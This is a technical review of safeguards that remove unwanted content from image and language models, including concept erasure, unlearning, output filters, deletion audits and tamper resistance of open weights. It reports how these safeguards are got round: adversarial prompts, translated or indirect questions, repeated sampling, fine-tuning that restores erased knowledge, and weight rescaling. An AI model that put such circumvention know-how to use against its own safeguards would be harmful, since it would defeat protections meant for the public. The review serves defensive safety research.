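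An output classifier is more promising to combine with guidance or erasure, since it classifies the image itself and doesn't depend on how the prompt was worded. It can still miss some of the same cases they do. Suppose guidance leaves 10% of images unsafe and the classifier normally catches 95% of unsafe images. If their failures are independent, 0.5% of images are unsafe and get through. If guidance has instead made the remaining unsafe images borderline, and the classifier catches only 70% of those, 3% get through.

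The only reliable way to find the combined failure rate is to run both safeguards together on the same prompts, and this takes many prompts. For example, DUO at β = 1,000 failed on 27 of 95 nudity prompts. Even if a second safeguard had stopped all 27, its true failure rate on prompts that DUO fails on could still be as high as about 10%, and the pair's overall rate as high as about 3%, at the 95% confidence level.

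### From Stable Diffusion 1.4 to newer models

In FLUX, a newer image model than Stable Diffusion 1.4, words and image regions attend to each other, whereas in Stable Diffusion only the image regions attend to the words. *ForceForget* (2026) reports that its adapter for Stable Diffusion's cross-attention layers can't be applied directly to FLUX for this reason. *SHIFT* (2026) reports that several older methods were adapted to FLUX without recommended settings, which makes their results there hard to reproduce.

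*Differential Vector Erasure* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) compared many of these methods on FLUX.1-dev by counting exposed body parts in images generated from the I2P prompts. The count was 605 without a safeguard. The middle column comes from the MACE paper, which had made a similar count on Stable Diffusion 1.4.

| Method | Body parts removed, Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Body parts removed, FLUX.1-dev |
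|---|---|---|
| ESD | 83% | 16% |
| UCE | 76% | 71% |
| MACE | 85% | 58% |
| EraseAnything, designed for FLUX | – | 67% |
| Negative prompt | – | 73% |
| SLD-Max | – | 40% |
| SAFREE | – | 27% |
| Differential Vector Erasure (DVE) | – | 76% |

The order of the three older weight edits changed completely. UCE kept most of its effect on FLUX but did considerable damage to the model's output, raising the FID from 21.3 to 30.7 and lowering the CLIP score from 30.9 to 24.6. MACE did less damage, with an FID of 24.2.

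ESD's 16% may be too low. The FLUX figures for the first four methods come from EraseAnything's own paper. In a separate test by Zhang and colleagues, a detector found nudity in 4.6% of ESD's I2P images and 4.7% of EraseAnything's, compared with 8.1% of the original model's. The two methods were about equally weak against Ring-A-Bell prompts, with attack success rates between 57% and 67%.

SLD transferred badly to FLUX, where Max was the only official setting that made a visible difference. Zhang and colleagues searched for better settings and got SLD to remove 64% of the body parts, but the pictures were blurry and full of artifacts. The CLIP score didn't reflect these defects and was higher than the original model's.

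Negative prompts did nearly as well as DVE on I2P but failed when Zhang and colleagues used them to erase objects. A classifier still recognised the unwanted object in 83% of images, against 88% without a safeguard. The object prompts were short and named the same thing as the negative prompt. If the two texts are identical, e(prompt) − e(unsafe) is zero, and the formula for negative prompting reduces to

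e = e(unsafe) + s · 0 = e(unsafe)

The sampler then follows the unguided prediction for the content it was supposed to avoid. This argument is not specific to FLUX. It suggests that negative prompts are weakest against the most direct requests, though a service can catch those by screening the prompt.

DVE is a sampling-time method designed for flow-matching models such as FLUX. At each step it predicts the velocity for the unwanted concept and for a harmless alternative, such as "nudity" and "dressed". Let Δ be the direction from the first to the second, scaled to length 1, and let v be the velocity for the user's prompt, pointing from noise towards the image. DVE computes s = v · Δ, which is strongly negative if the image is heading for the unwanted concept, and corrects the velocity only if s is below a threshold τ:

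v(new) = v + γ(τ − s) · Δ

With the recommended γ = 3 and τ = −15, a score of −25 gives a push of 30, and a score of −10 gives none. Without this selection, a version of DVE with γ = 2 removed 96% of the body parts, but FID rose to 41.5.

DVE's two extra predictions per step tripled the time per image, from 5.5 to 16.4 seconds. This implies that FLUX.1-dev normally makes only one prediction per step, so a negative prompt, which adds no computation on Stable Diffusion 1.4, would probably double the computation on FLUX. Applying DVE only during the first eight of 28 steps cut the time to 8.6 seconds and still removed 65% of the body parts.

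Results on Stable Diffusion 3 also differ from those on version 1.4. In Kil and colleagues' I2P tests, SAFREE raised the share of acceptable images by 19.5 percentage points on version 1.4 but only 6.7 on version 3. UCE lowered it by 1.2 points on version 1.4 but raised it by 7.4 on version 3. Cai and colleagues found that SAFREE cut the success rate of adversarial Ring-A-Bell prompts from 71% to 22% on version 1.4, from 53% to 24% on SDXL, and from 65% to 43% on version 3.5. But on another set of adversarial prompts, SAFREE worked about as well on version 3.5 as on 1.4.

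A ranking from Stable Diffusion 1.4 is therefore a weak guide to which method will work best on a newer model. None of these tests on newer models includes AdvUnlearn, so its strong results are unconfirmed there. However, TEA's partial success on FLUX suggests that training the text encoder can still help. Methods made for newer models are also improving quickly. *GEM* (2026), a weight edit for FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3, reports stronger removal than EraseFlow, the previous leader, with less damage to harmless prompts.

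The trade-off between removal and quality also appears on FLUX. *SHIFT* steers that model by changing its internal activations, and stronger steering removed more unwanted content but raised FID and lowered the CLIP score, as SLD's stronger presets do on Stable Diffusion 1.4.

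## The same choice in language models

Developers of language models also have to choose between steering outputs and changing weights. They usually want to suppress knowledge, such as a person's private details, the text of a copyrighted book or facts that would help someone build a weapon. Most safeguards for image models have a counterpart for language models.

| Method | What the developer changes | Closest image safeguard |
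|---|---|---|
| Instruction to avoid a topic | The text that precedes the user's request | Asking for a gentleman without a mustache |
| Logit steering | The score of each possible next token | Negative prompts and SLD |
| Activation steering | The network's internal values as it runs | SHIFT |
| Filter on questions or answers | What reaches the model or the user | Prompt screening and output classifiers |
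| Unlearning | The weights | ESD, UCE, MACE and DUO |

A language model processes an instruction as ordinary text and may not follow it, so an instruction is less like a negative prompt than it seems. Logit steering is closer because, like image guidance, it adds the difference between two predictions. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Tan et al., 2025) describes several versions. DExperts combines the main model with an "expert" and an "anti-expert" at every token. δ-unlearning uses two small models, only one of which has unlearned the target, and adds the difference between their logits to a large model's logits.

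In activation steering, the developer finds a direction in the network's activations that separates two kinds of text, such as loving and hateful sentences, and adds a multiple of it while the model runs. A related method uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits the activations into more interpretable features. The developer finds features that respond strongly to the unwanted material and clamps them to negative values. *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) proposes a conditional version of this clamping as an alternative to training the weights, which takes more computation.

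### Unlearning by gradient ascent, NPO and RMU

Unlearning starts from a forget set and a retain set. Ideally, the resulting model behaves as if the developer had trained it on the retain set alone. Retraining from scratch would achieve this but usually costs too much, so developers fine-tune the existing model instead.

Let π(y|x) be the probability that the model gives answer y to question x. Gradient ascent minimises the average of log π(y|x) over the forget set, which makes those answers less and less likely. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, found that gradient ascent on its own improves forgetting briefly, but then the model's general ability collapses and it writes gibberish. One reason is that training pushes just as hard against answers that the model has already stopped giving.

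Negative preference optimisation (NPO) weakens the push as forgetting proceeds. Its loss is

(2/β) · average of log(1 + rᵝ) over the forget set, where r = π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)

Here π₀ is the original model's probability, so r measures how much of the answer's original probability is left. The gradient of this loss is the gradient-ascent gradient multiplied by

w = 2rᵝ/(1 + rᵝ)

At the start, r and w are both 1. If training has halved the probability of each of an answer's 20 tokens, r is about one in a million. With β = 0.1, w is then 0.4, and training on that answer continues at a reduced rate. With β = 1, w is about 0.000002, and training on it has practically stopped. As β approaches zero, w stays at 1 and NPO becomes gradient ascent.

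Developers usually add the ordinary prediction loss on the retain set as a second term, to protect everything else. Zhang and colleagues derived NPO from the same preference optimisation that DUO uses for images, but NPO uses only the rejected answer, so the model learns to avoid that answer without learning a replacement.

*Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) contrasts NPO, which works on output probabilities, with Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), which works on activations. RMU minimises

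average of ‖h(x) − c·u‖² over the forget set + α · average of ‖h(x) − h₀(x)‖² over the retain set

where h(x) is the activation at a chosen layer, h₀(x) is the original model's activation there, u is a fixed random direction and c sets the target's length. The later layers then receive much the same meaningless signal for every question about the forbidden subject. RMU updates only the chosen layer and the two before it, so whatever knowledge the other layers hold stays where it was.

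A fixed scaling coefficient c works poorly in deeper layers. Adaptive RMU, described in *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025), therefore scales the target to the length of the original activation. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) also replaces the random direction with one that concentrates on features relevant to the forget set.

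### Prompts and filters against fine-tuning

Thaker, Maurya and colleagues (2024), in *Guardrail Baselines for Unlearning in LLMs*, made an early comparison of simple prompts and filters with fine-tuning. They used three benchmarks:

- Who's Harry Potter has 300 questions about the books. GPT-4 scores each answer from 0 to 5 for familiarity with them.
- TOFU has 4,000 questions and answers about 200 invented authors. The task is to forget 1%, 5% or 10% of the authors.
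- WMDP has expert multiple-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry, as a proxy for knowledge useful in making weapons or attacking computers.

A short instruction before every Harry Potter question, telling the model to answer as if it had never known the books, halved LLaMA-2-7B's familiarity score, though 20 steps of fine-tuning lowered it more. Larger models followed the instruction better, and GPT-4 with the instruction beat every LLaMA-2 model, including the fine-tuned ones.

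The instruction also affected scores on unrelated tests. On HellaSwag, where the model chooses the most sensible of four endings to a passage, the instruction lowered LLaMA-2-7B's accuracy from 0.577 to 0.189, while fine-tuning lowered it only to 0.557. Random guessing would give 0.25, so the instruction probably disrupted how the model handled the test rather than removing its common sense. On two of the other three tests, accuracy hardly changed or rose slightly.

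On TOFU the instruction had no effect, so Thaker and colleagues filtered the answers instead. In the table, the first figure is the percentage of questions about forgotten authors that the system declined to answer, and the second is the percentage of other questions it answered correctly.

| Filter | Forget 1% | Forget 5% | Forget 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, given the names | 95 / 99.8 | 97.5 / 99.6 | 92 / 99.5 |
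| LLaMA-2-7B, given the names | 82.5 / 75 | 99.5 / 10 | 92.5 / 21 |
| LLaMA-2-7B with a trained classifier | 97 / 99 | 99 / 99 | 97 / 93 |
| Keyword search for the names | 100 / 100 | 94 / 100 | 92 / 100 |

Three of the four filters caught over 90% of the forget-set questions and let nearly everything else through. The untrained LLaMA-2 filter reached similar catch rates on the larger sets only by also blocking most harmless answers. Keyword search did well because nearly every TOFU question names its author, and GPT-4 had an advantage because it had written the TOFU data. The results therefore reflect the benchmark as much as the filters, which was part of Thaker and colleagues' point.

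WMDP answers are single letters, so an output filter can't tell from them whether the content is hazardous. Thaker and colleagues therefore had LLaMA-2-7B decide whether each question would suit a general college exam. When it decided that a question would not, they told the main model to give a random wrong answer. The figures are percentages of correct answers. MMLU tests broad knowledge that the model should keep.

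| Method | Biology | Cybersecurity | Chemistry | MMLU, virology | MMLU, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.7 | 44.0 | 45.8 | 52.4 | 58.1 |
| Instruction | 48.7 | 39.8 | 39.0 | 41.6 | 46.1 |
| Input filter | 47.5 | 37.4 | 35.3 | 48.2 | 56.6 |
| RMU | 31.2 | 28.2 | 45.8 | 25.9 | 57.1 |

RMU removed far more of the model's knowledge of dangerous biology than the filter did. It also reduced accuracy on ordinary virology questions to the level of guessing, although the average MMLU score fell by only one point.

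Thaker and colleagues assume "honest but curious" users, who reach the model only through an API and ask ordinary questions. They didn't test jailbreaks. They argue that privacy unlearning matters mainly in closed services, where only the outputs count, because an edit can't recall weights that people already hold. That argument is reasonable for private data, but users who want weapon instructions are unlikely to limit themselves to ordinary questions.

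### Newer models, other languages and indirect questions

Two years later, Pan and Wang (2026), in *ICCU*, retested adapted versions of the filters. A prompted Llama-3-8B refused only 50% to 68% of the TOFU questions about forgotten authors, and LLaMA-2-7B refused 18% to 23%. On WMDP, refusals ranged from 33% to 76%, depending on the model and subject. With Qwen3-14B, the filter also refused 28% of harmless MMLU questions. These filters judged the question, while Thaker and colleagues' TOFU filters judged the answer, so the results aren't strictly comparable. Still, Pan and Wang's results give little support to the idea that a newer model makes a one-line filter reliable.

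The trained classifier caught every TOFU question in its original wording but failed when Pan and Wang translated the questions. The table gives the percentage of questions about forgotten authors that each system refused when 10% of the authors were on the list.

| Wording | Trained classifier | ICCU |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 100 | 92.5 |
| Paraphrased | 92.0 | 94.0 |
| French | 49.2 | 93.8 |
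| Portuguese | 11.5 | 92.5 |
| Russian | 11.3 | 94.5 |

ICCU, Pan and Wang's own method, groups the forget set into topics and has a language model write a refusal rule for each. It compares a new question with the topics using a multilingual embedding model. If the question is close enough, a language model checks it against the relevant rules. The embedding model probably accounts for most of the advantage in other languages, and a classifier built on the same embeddings might do as well. ICCU also withstood two standard jailbreak wrappers, but Pan and Wang did not test attackers who adapt to it.

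Pan and Wang's comparison with fine-tuning is less convincing. In their test, Llama-3-8B's MMLU accuracy fell from 61% to 26% after RMU, close to guessing, whereas Thaker and colleagues report a loss of one point with RMU. Repeated unlearning may have caused much of the damage, because Pan and Wang processed the three WMDP subjects as successive requests.

Filters and unlearning both have trouble with indirect questions. *Scalable and Robust LLM Unlearning by Correcting Responses with Retrieved Exclusions* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested this with TOFU questions rewritten so that they no longer named the author. One asks about the father of a Taiwanese author known for leadership books. On these questions, RMU reduced leaks by only 6.7% compared with the original model. ECO, which corrupts the model's input when a classifier flags the question, reduced them by 11.2%. Image models with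 an erased concept have the same weakness when a prompt describes the concept instead of naming it.

Kim and colleagues' system, CURE, writes a draft answer, looks up the facts it should withhold, and rewrites the draft if it contains any of them. CURE reduced leaks from indirect questions by 69.2% and made answers take 32% longer on average. But it needs a stored list of the excluded facts, so a provider using it to honour a deletion request has to keep a copy of the information it was asked to delete.

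Kim and colleagues also checked how often models gave one of the listed options on multiple-choice tests. After RMU, the model answered 1.9% of WMDP biology questions correctly, but only 7.5% of its answers were listed options, so much of its apparent forgetting was incoherence. CURE gave a listed option 97.4% of the time but was right in only 0.08% of cases. Random guessing would be right about 25% of the time, so the system must be using the correct answer to avoid it. If its wrong choices vary, someone could find the right answer by repeating the question and seeing which option never appears.

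### Divergence Decoding

Logit steering can aim directly at the behaviour of a retrained model. Merchant and Levy (2026), in *Divergence Decoding*, do this with two small helper models. In their TOFU tests, they trained helper p on all the data and helper q only on the data to keep. The difference between the helpers estimates how the large model, P, would change if its developer retrained it without the forget set. At each token, the program computes

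ℓ = ℓ_P + α(ℓ_q − ℓ_p)

where each ℓ is a list of logits and α sets the strength.

Suppose P's next token will name the profession of a fictional author's father, and only three tokens are possible. Both P and p have learned from the forget set that the father is an engineer.

| Token | ℓ_P | ℓ_p | ℓ_q | Probability without steering | α = 1 | α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| engineer | 3 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 67% | 21% | 9% |
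| judge | 2 | 1 | 1 | 24% | 58% | 67% |
| teacher | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 9% | 21% | 24% |

The helpers' logits differ only for "engineer", so the program lowers only that logit. With α = 1, it falls from 3 to 3 + (0.5 − 2.5) = 1. When the helpers' logits match for every token, P's probabilities don't change, and the method doesn't need a separate step to decide whether a question is sensitive.

In terms of probabilities, the rule samples in proportion to P · (q/p)^α. If the helpers' ratio q/p equalled the ratio of the retrained large model to P, α = 1 would reproduce the retrained model. A larger α can overshoot, much as negative prompts favour images that are extremely unlike the unwanted content. Merchant and Levy give the example of testing a trading strategy on the 2008 financial crisis. The model should give a recession the probability that people gave it at the time, but a model that has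 unlearned too strongly would give it a lower probability.

They also tried a rank rule, which blocks the k tokens on which the helpers diverge most. This rule is cruder because it blocks k tokens even when there is nothing to hide.

### Results on TOFU and MUSE

The TOFU test used an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with 1-billion-parameter helpers, and the task was to make it forget 10% of the authors. A higher forgetting score means less of the target remains. The privacy score falls when the model unlearns too little or too much. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the other three, so one low score reduces it sharply.

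| Method | Overall | Forgetting | Privacy | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.38 | 1.00 |
| Retrained model | 0.78 | 0.53 | 0.98 | 1.03 |
| Divergence Decoding, linear | 0.78 | 0.56 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Divergence Decoding, rank | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Divergence Decoding, distilled | 0.73 | 0.51 | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| NPO | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.68 | 0.82 |
| RMU | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.74 | 0.69 |
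| Gradient ascent | 0.63 | 0.51 | 0.61 | 0.87 |

The linear rule comes very close to the retrained model on every score. Retraining is the ideal by definition, so the rank rule's 0.85 doesn't make it better. The rank rule suppresses the authors' details more than a model that had never seen them would, which raises its overall score.

These results depend on good helpers. In this test, q was a smaller retrained model, which the developer can build only with suitable retain data. The helpers also belonged to the same model family as P. With helpers from other families, the best overall score was 0.59, below NPO and RMU, so Merchant and Levy's description of such helpers as still competitive is generous for TOFU.

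MUSE tests whether a model has forgotten a set of news articles or books, using questions about their content and a separate check of whether the model can reproduce the text word for word. On the news set, Divergence Decoding did slightly better than the strongest older methods on the questions and worse on verbatim text. Merchant and Levy suggest that simple filters do well on verbatim text because they only have to recognise a string. Helpers that only count three-word sequences also did well on some MUSE tests with very little computation, but failed almost completely on TOFU.

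Steering makes a forbidden answer less likely but not impossible, so repeated attempts can still produce it. In the example with α = 1.5, "engineer" has a 9% chance each time, and ten independent attempts have a 61% chance of producing it at least once. A retrained model might also guess "engineer" that often, so the retrained model is the right comparison. On a test of how much forgotten information comes back over many attempts, the distilled version matched the retrained model. The two steering rules did somewhat worse, though Merchant and Levy call them competitive.

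### The cost of two helpers

Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter. If the large model has N parameters and each of its two helpers has n, the helpers raise the total from 2N to 2(N + 2n) operations per token, a relative increase of 2n/N. Two 1-billion-parameter helpers add about 2.9% to the computation of a 70-billion-parameter model and 25% to that of the 8-billion-parameter model in the TOFU test. Measurements on more than 1,200 combinations of models agreed closely with the formula.

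When the helpers ran on their own processors at the same time as the large model, most combinations took less than 0.1% longer, a delay users would barely notice. The extra computation is also small compared with SLD's third prediction.

### A test on images

The same formula works for image models that generate a picture as a sequence of tokens. Merchant and Levy took one such model, trained on labelled photographs, and randomly divided its dog breeds into a half to forget and a half to keep. They fine-tuned p on the breeds to forget and q on the breeds to keep. GPT-4o-mini estimated the probability that each picture showed the requested breed.

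The average for forgotten breeds fell from 97% without steering to 20% at α = 1 and 1% at α = 5, while the average for the breeds to keep stayed at about 96%. The method therefore separated similar classes well, something many image erasure methods do poorly.

Steering worsened the pictures made for forgotten breeds. A judge model rated them better than the unsteered pictures in 38% of pairwise comparisons at α = 1 and 31% at α = 5, where 50% would mean equal quality. Merchant and Levy estimate that at α = 5 a user would need two attempts on average to get a picture that lacks the breed and is at least as good as the original. By their figures, it would take about three, since only 31% of attempts pass the quality test. FID also rose for the breeds to keep, from 18.2 to 19.2 at α = 1 and 22.8 at α = 5, though the judges' comparisons showed little difference for those breeds.

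The experiment didn't include diffusion models, which have no token logits. A developer could apply the same difference to noise predictions, but the experiment doesn't show how well that would work.

### Moving the steering into the weights

Distillation trains one model to imitate another. Merchant and Levy freeze the steered system as the teacher and train a copy of the large model, the student, to match the teacher's token probabilities on the forget set. The loss is

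T² · KL(softmax(ℓ_student/T) ‖ softmax(ℓ_teacher/T))

KL measures how far one distribution is from another, and the temperature T controls how much the less likely tokens count. After training, the developer can discard the helpers and run the student alone. ESD similarly stores negative guidance in an image model.

The distilled model scored 0.73 on TOFU, between the steered system and the older unlearning methods. Merchant and Levy also measured how much the loss would change each layer and found that the effect peaked in the middle of the network, where earlier research located factual associations. They conclude that distillation does more than patch the final layers. This is only weak evidence of removal, because the measurement shows where training would act, not what is left afterwards.

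Distillation repays its cost once the service has generated enough text. Steering adds 4n operations to every token, while distillation takes 6N + 4n operations for every training token. If the forget set has d tokens and training goes through it E times, the costs are equal after

I = E · d · (1 + 3N/2n)

generated tokens. With a 70-billion-parameter model, 1-billion-parameter helpers, a forget set of one million tokens and ten passes, I is about 1.06 billion tokens, or roughly two million answers of 500 tokens each. A busy service would pass that point quickly, but a company running one financial analysis might never reach it. The formula covers only one training run. Searching for good settings could multiply the cost, and each new deletion request may need another round.

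### Evidence that the data is gone

Merchant and Levy argue that in many practical cases changing the weights is unnecessary and harms the model more than steering does. Their TOFU results support this if the only aim is to control what users see. But some deletion requests come from people with a legal right to erasure, who may want evidence that the provider has complied.

Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh (2026), in *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap*, object that methods of this kind leave no evidence of deletion in the weights. The audit they propose compares the original model with the unlearned one:

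G = average over the answer's tokens of [log p₀(token) − log p_u(token)]

Here p₀ and p_u are the probabilities from the original and unlearned models. If a token's probability falls from 0.50 to 0.005, its gap is log 100, or about 4.6. The audit score is the chance that a randomly chosen forgotten answer has a larger gap than a randomly chosen retained one. A score of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 means none. Steering alone leaves the weights unchanged, so every gap is zero and the score is 0.5.

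A provider could calculate the gap from the steered probabilities, but this would be evidence only about the service, not the weights. Someone who switched off the helpers would get the original model back. Helper p would also contain a second copy of the knowledge, because the provider trained that helper on the data it was supposed to delete.

Changing the weights doesn't guarantee a good audit score either. On TOFU, with the same model and forget-set sizes as above, NPO scored 1.000 and RMU 0.999, but gradient ascent scored 0.623. On the book half of MUSE, RMU scored 0.529, close to no separation. A high score can also mislead, because an edit may make one wording of an answer unlikely while the model still reveals the fact when asked indirectly.

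Tiwary and colleagues' remedy weakens their own objection. They first train the unlearned model to widen G on the forget set, so G is no longer independent evidence. Their system then drafts answers with the original model and uses the unlearned one only to reject drafts that reveal too much. The provider can present an unlearned model that passes the audit, but the answers still come from the original model, which contains the data.

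*Deletion You Can Check* (2026) proposes validating an audit before using it to judge any unlearning method. For data added in fine-tuning, the evaluator repeats the fine-tuning without the requested records and checks that the audit's results are correct on models whose deletion status is known. Validating the audit requires some retraining, but not for every request. It provides empirical evidence rather than a formal guarantee, and it doesn't extend to data from the model's original training, where comparable retraining would require far more computation.

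## Choosing safeguards for a closed service and for an open release

People who download an open model can leave out its guidance and output classifier, so lasting protection has to come from weight edits or filtered training data. How well these work depends on how much further training it takes to get the model to produce the unwanted content.

### Retraining an erased image model

Deliberately restoring an erased concept often takes little work. *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (2026) took six versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4, each with Van Gogh's style erased by a different method, and trained them for 100 steps on pictures in that style. With AdvUnlearn, the share of images without the style fell from 92% to 72.5%. With ESD, UCE and two other older methods, it ended between 1.5% and 18.5%. It fell furthest with the paper's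 own method, from 99% to zero, which the paper presents as possibly useful if a developer later wants the style back. *Erased or Dormant?* (2025) also used light fine-tuning to restore objects that ESD and UCE had erased, with high image quality.

AdvUnlearn's 72.5% probably overstates its tamper resistance. The added training changed only the image network, but AdvUnlearn normally edits the text encoder, and anyone with the weights can replace the edited encoder with the original.

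Erased concepts can also return by accident. In *Unstable Unlearning*, Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024) erased concepts from Stable Diffusion 1.4, then fine-tuned the model on other, randomly chosen concepts of the same kind. For example, after erasing 100 celebrities, they fine-tuned the model on pictures of different celebrities. The table gives the percentage of images in which a classifier found the erased content, before and after this harmless fine-tuning.

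| Method | Celebrities | Objects | Unsafe content |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 14 → 95 | 19 → 99 | 55 → 84 |
| EraseDiff | 0 → 69 | 0.2 → 99.5 | 32 → 88 |
| MACE | 4 → 39 | 4.5 → 3.3 | 28 → 32 |
| UCE | 0.1 → 0.4 | 2.3 → 3.0 | 65 → 67 |

UCE barely changed, but 65% of its images were unsafe to begin with, so there was little protection against unsafe content to lose. Its results on celebrities and objects are more impressive, but UCE is still not tamper-resistant, because training on the erased concept itself quickly undid it in the Van Gogh test.

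Suriyakumar and colleagues also found that an erased concept can appear even when the prompt doesn't ask for it. After harmless fine-tuning, a model asked for an airplane sometimes drew a car, one of the erased objects. ESD, UCE and MACE all had this problem in at least one of the object tests. A developer who checks a fine-tuned model only with prompts that name the erased concept would miss these cases.

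The amount of fine-tuning needed to restore an erased concept depends on the concept and on which layers the edit changed. *Projected Gradient Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Aladawi, Alam and Karray, 2026) reports fine-tuning erased models on up to 500 images of other concepts. In a model erased with ESD-u, golf balls returned after only 50 images and Van Gogh's style after roughly 300. With ESD-x, golf balls returned after about 200 images and the style didn't return. Receler, the method trained against adversarial prompts, kept both concepts suppressed. The researchers suggest that ESD-u is easier to reverse because it edits the same layers that ordinary fine-tuning changes. They call the training data unrelated, but their test starts with the concepts closest to the target, so restoring a concept with fully unrelated images might take longer.

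They also propose a hardening step for models that have already been through erasure. The program runs the model on concepts that look like the target, such as pearls and eggs for a golf ball, and records which directions in each layer these concepts use. It then trains the model a little more, after removing those directions from every update:

g(new) = g − gP

Here g is the ordinary update for a layer and P is the projection onto the recorded directions. The step takes about six minutes, compared with two hours for Meta-Unlearning, an earlier defence. With ESD-u, the step meant that golf balls returned after about 200 images instead of about 50, and Van Gogh's style no longer crossed the 30% recognition rate that counted as a return.

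Later fine-tuning can undo the erasure even after hardening, although Aladawi and colleagues claim that hardening guarantees it can't. The projection limits only the developer's own updates, and the next person to train the model won't use it. Golf balls did come back, and Van Gogh came close, with a peak of 28.6%. If each check used about 21 images, as the printed percentages suggest, one more recognisable Van Gogh would have counted as a return.

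### Filtering the training data of a language model

Unlearning in language models has the same weakness. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, cite many studies in which at most a few hundred steps of fine-tuning undid safeguards added after training. Distilling a steered system into the weights, as Merchant and Levy do, also changes the model only after it has learned the material, so a developer should expect the change to be easy to reverse until someone shows otherwise.

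O'Brien and colleagues instead tried to keep the model from learning the material. They trained several language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, on 550 billion tokens each. Before training, they used a keyword search to find documents with at least two terms related to dangerous biology. In one version, they then used a small classifier to select which of these documents to remove from the last stage of training. In a stricter version, they removed all of them, about 8% of the main training set. The filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training.

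The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general tests and much worse on WMDP's biology questions. They resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of the relevant biology text, more than ten times what the best methods applied after training could resist.

The main comparison was with circuit breaking, which trains the model to scramble its internal activations when it processes forbidden material. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text soon made circuit breaking ineffective but didn't improve the knowledge of dangerous biology in models trained on filtered data. This matters for an open release because many people will fine-tune the model for harmless reasons.

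Circuit breaking worked better than filtering when the prompt included a passage with the answer. Filtered models used the passage and answered well, while models with circuit breaking did not. A filtered model with a search tool could therefore provide much of the information it never learned. Using both methods protected against more kinds of attack, but none of the defences withstood fine-tuning combined with such a passage.

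O'Brien and colleagues also tried adding false biology to the training data, so that the model would learn the wrong answers. This didn't clearly help, and it often made filtered models better at the biology questions. They suspect that the false documents still taught the model enough about the style of the subject to guess well.

### Skills that a filter doesn't reach

Filtering training data seems to work best on precise facts that appear in few documents. O'Brien and colleagues cite other studies in which models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to provoke into harmful behaviour. They suggest that removing documents does little to prevent rudeness or willingness to help with a harmful request, because neither depends on a particular set of facts.

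Hacking may be another hard case. Finding flaws in software takes much the same skills as writing it, so a model that programs well probably needs few examples of attacks to learn hacking.

### Suppressing a subject during training

The documents that a filter removes can still be useful to the developer. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, use them to train the model against the subject while it is learning everything else. They tested this with medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They removed the most medical fifth of the training text, then interrupted ordinary training every 50 steps for one step in the opposite direction:

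θ(new) = θ + c · η · ∇ℓ(medical text)

Here θ stands for the weights, ℓ is the model's prediction error, η is the current learning rate and c sets the strength of the step. An ordinary step subtracts the gradient to reduce the error, while this one, called gradient ascent, adds it to increase the error on medical text. Gradient ascent often ruins a finished model, but here ordinary training between these steps can repair the general damage.

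Glarou and Jaggi then fine-tuned each model on medical papers until it predicted this kind of text as well as a model trained on unfiltered data. These results are for models with about one billion parameters.

| Method | Medical tokens needed | Compared with filtering alone |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering whole documents | 0.10 million | 1× |
| Filtering, then RMU | 0.15 million | 1.5× |
| Filtering individual tokens | 0.23 million | 2.2× |
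| Filtering with suppression during training (DETER) | 2.09 million | 20× |

The advantage over filtering alone grew with model size, from threefold at 113 million parameters to 20-fold at one billion. General prediction error hardly changed, though the model got somewhat worse at biology, the subject closest to medicine.

But undoing the safeguard took only 2.09 million tokens, about 0.01% of the roughly 20 billion used to train the largest model. When Glarou and Jaggi continued the attack to 0.08%, DETER's advantage over token filtering on medical questions disappeared. Their token counts aren't comparable with O'Brien and colleagues' 300 million, because one study measures how well the model predicts medical text and the other whether it can answer questions. DETER looks like a useful addition to filtering, but the factor of 20 may not carry over to a much larger model or to dangerous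 subjects.

### Why missing information doesn't guarantee slow recovery

Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, prove that a model with no information about a subject does not always take a long time to learn it. In their simplest example, the last layer of a network gives the same output for every input, so the output contains no information about the right answer. The earlier layers still compute all the useful features, and in a special case a single training step restores the ability.

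The same model can also learn at different speeds depending on how its weights are written down. An attention layer depends on the product of its query and key weights, so multiplying one by 8 and dividing the other by 8 leaves every output unchanged. Suppose q and k are single numbers, both equal to 1, and let g be the slope of the loss with respect to their product. A small training step with learning rate η changes the product by about

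−η · g · (q² + k²)

which is −2ηg. With q = 8 and k = 1/8, the product is still 1, but the same step changes it by about −64ηg, or 32 times as much. An attacker can make this change in one quick pass over the weights, without any data.

Rosati and colleagues fine-tuned the strictly filtered model and the unfiltered model from *Deep Ignorance* on WMDP biology questions for 293 steps, three times each.

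| Model | Steps to 60% accuracy in training | Final accuracy in training | Final accuracy on new questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 125 | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Filtered | 150 | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered, rescaled to learn faster | 125 | 69.3% | 54.0% |
| Unfiltered, rescaled to learn more slowly | 225 | 61.5% | 42.7% |

Rosati and colleagues' experiment doesn't fully support their conclusion that filtering may give little or no tamper resistance once an attacker can rescale the weights. The rescaled filtered model caught up on the questions used in training, which it could partly memorise, but was still 6 percentage points behind on new ones. With only three runs, that gap could be chance. A fair comparison would use an unfiltered model that is also rescaled to learn as fast as possible. The test also lasted only 293 steps, compared with 10,000 for O'Brien and colleagues.

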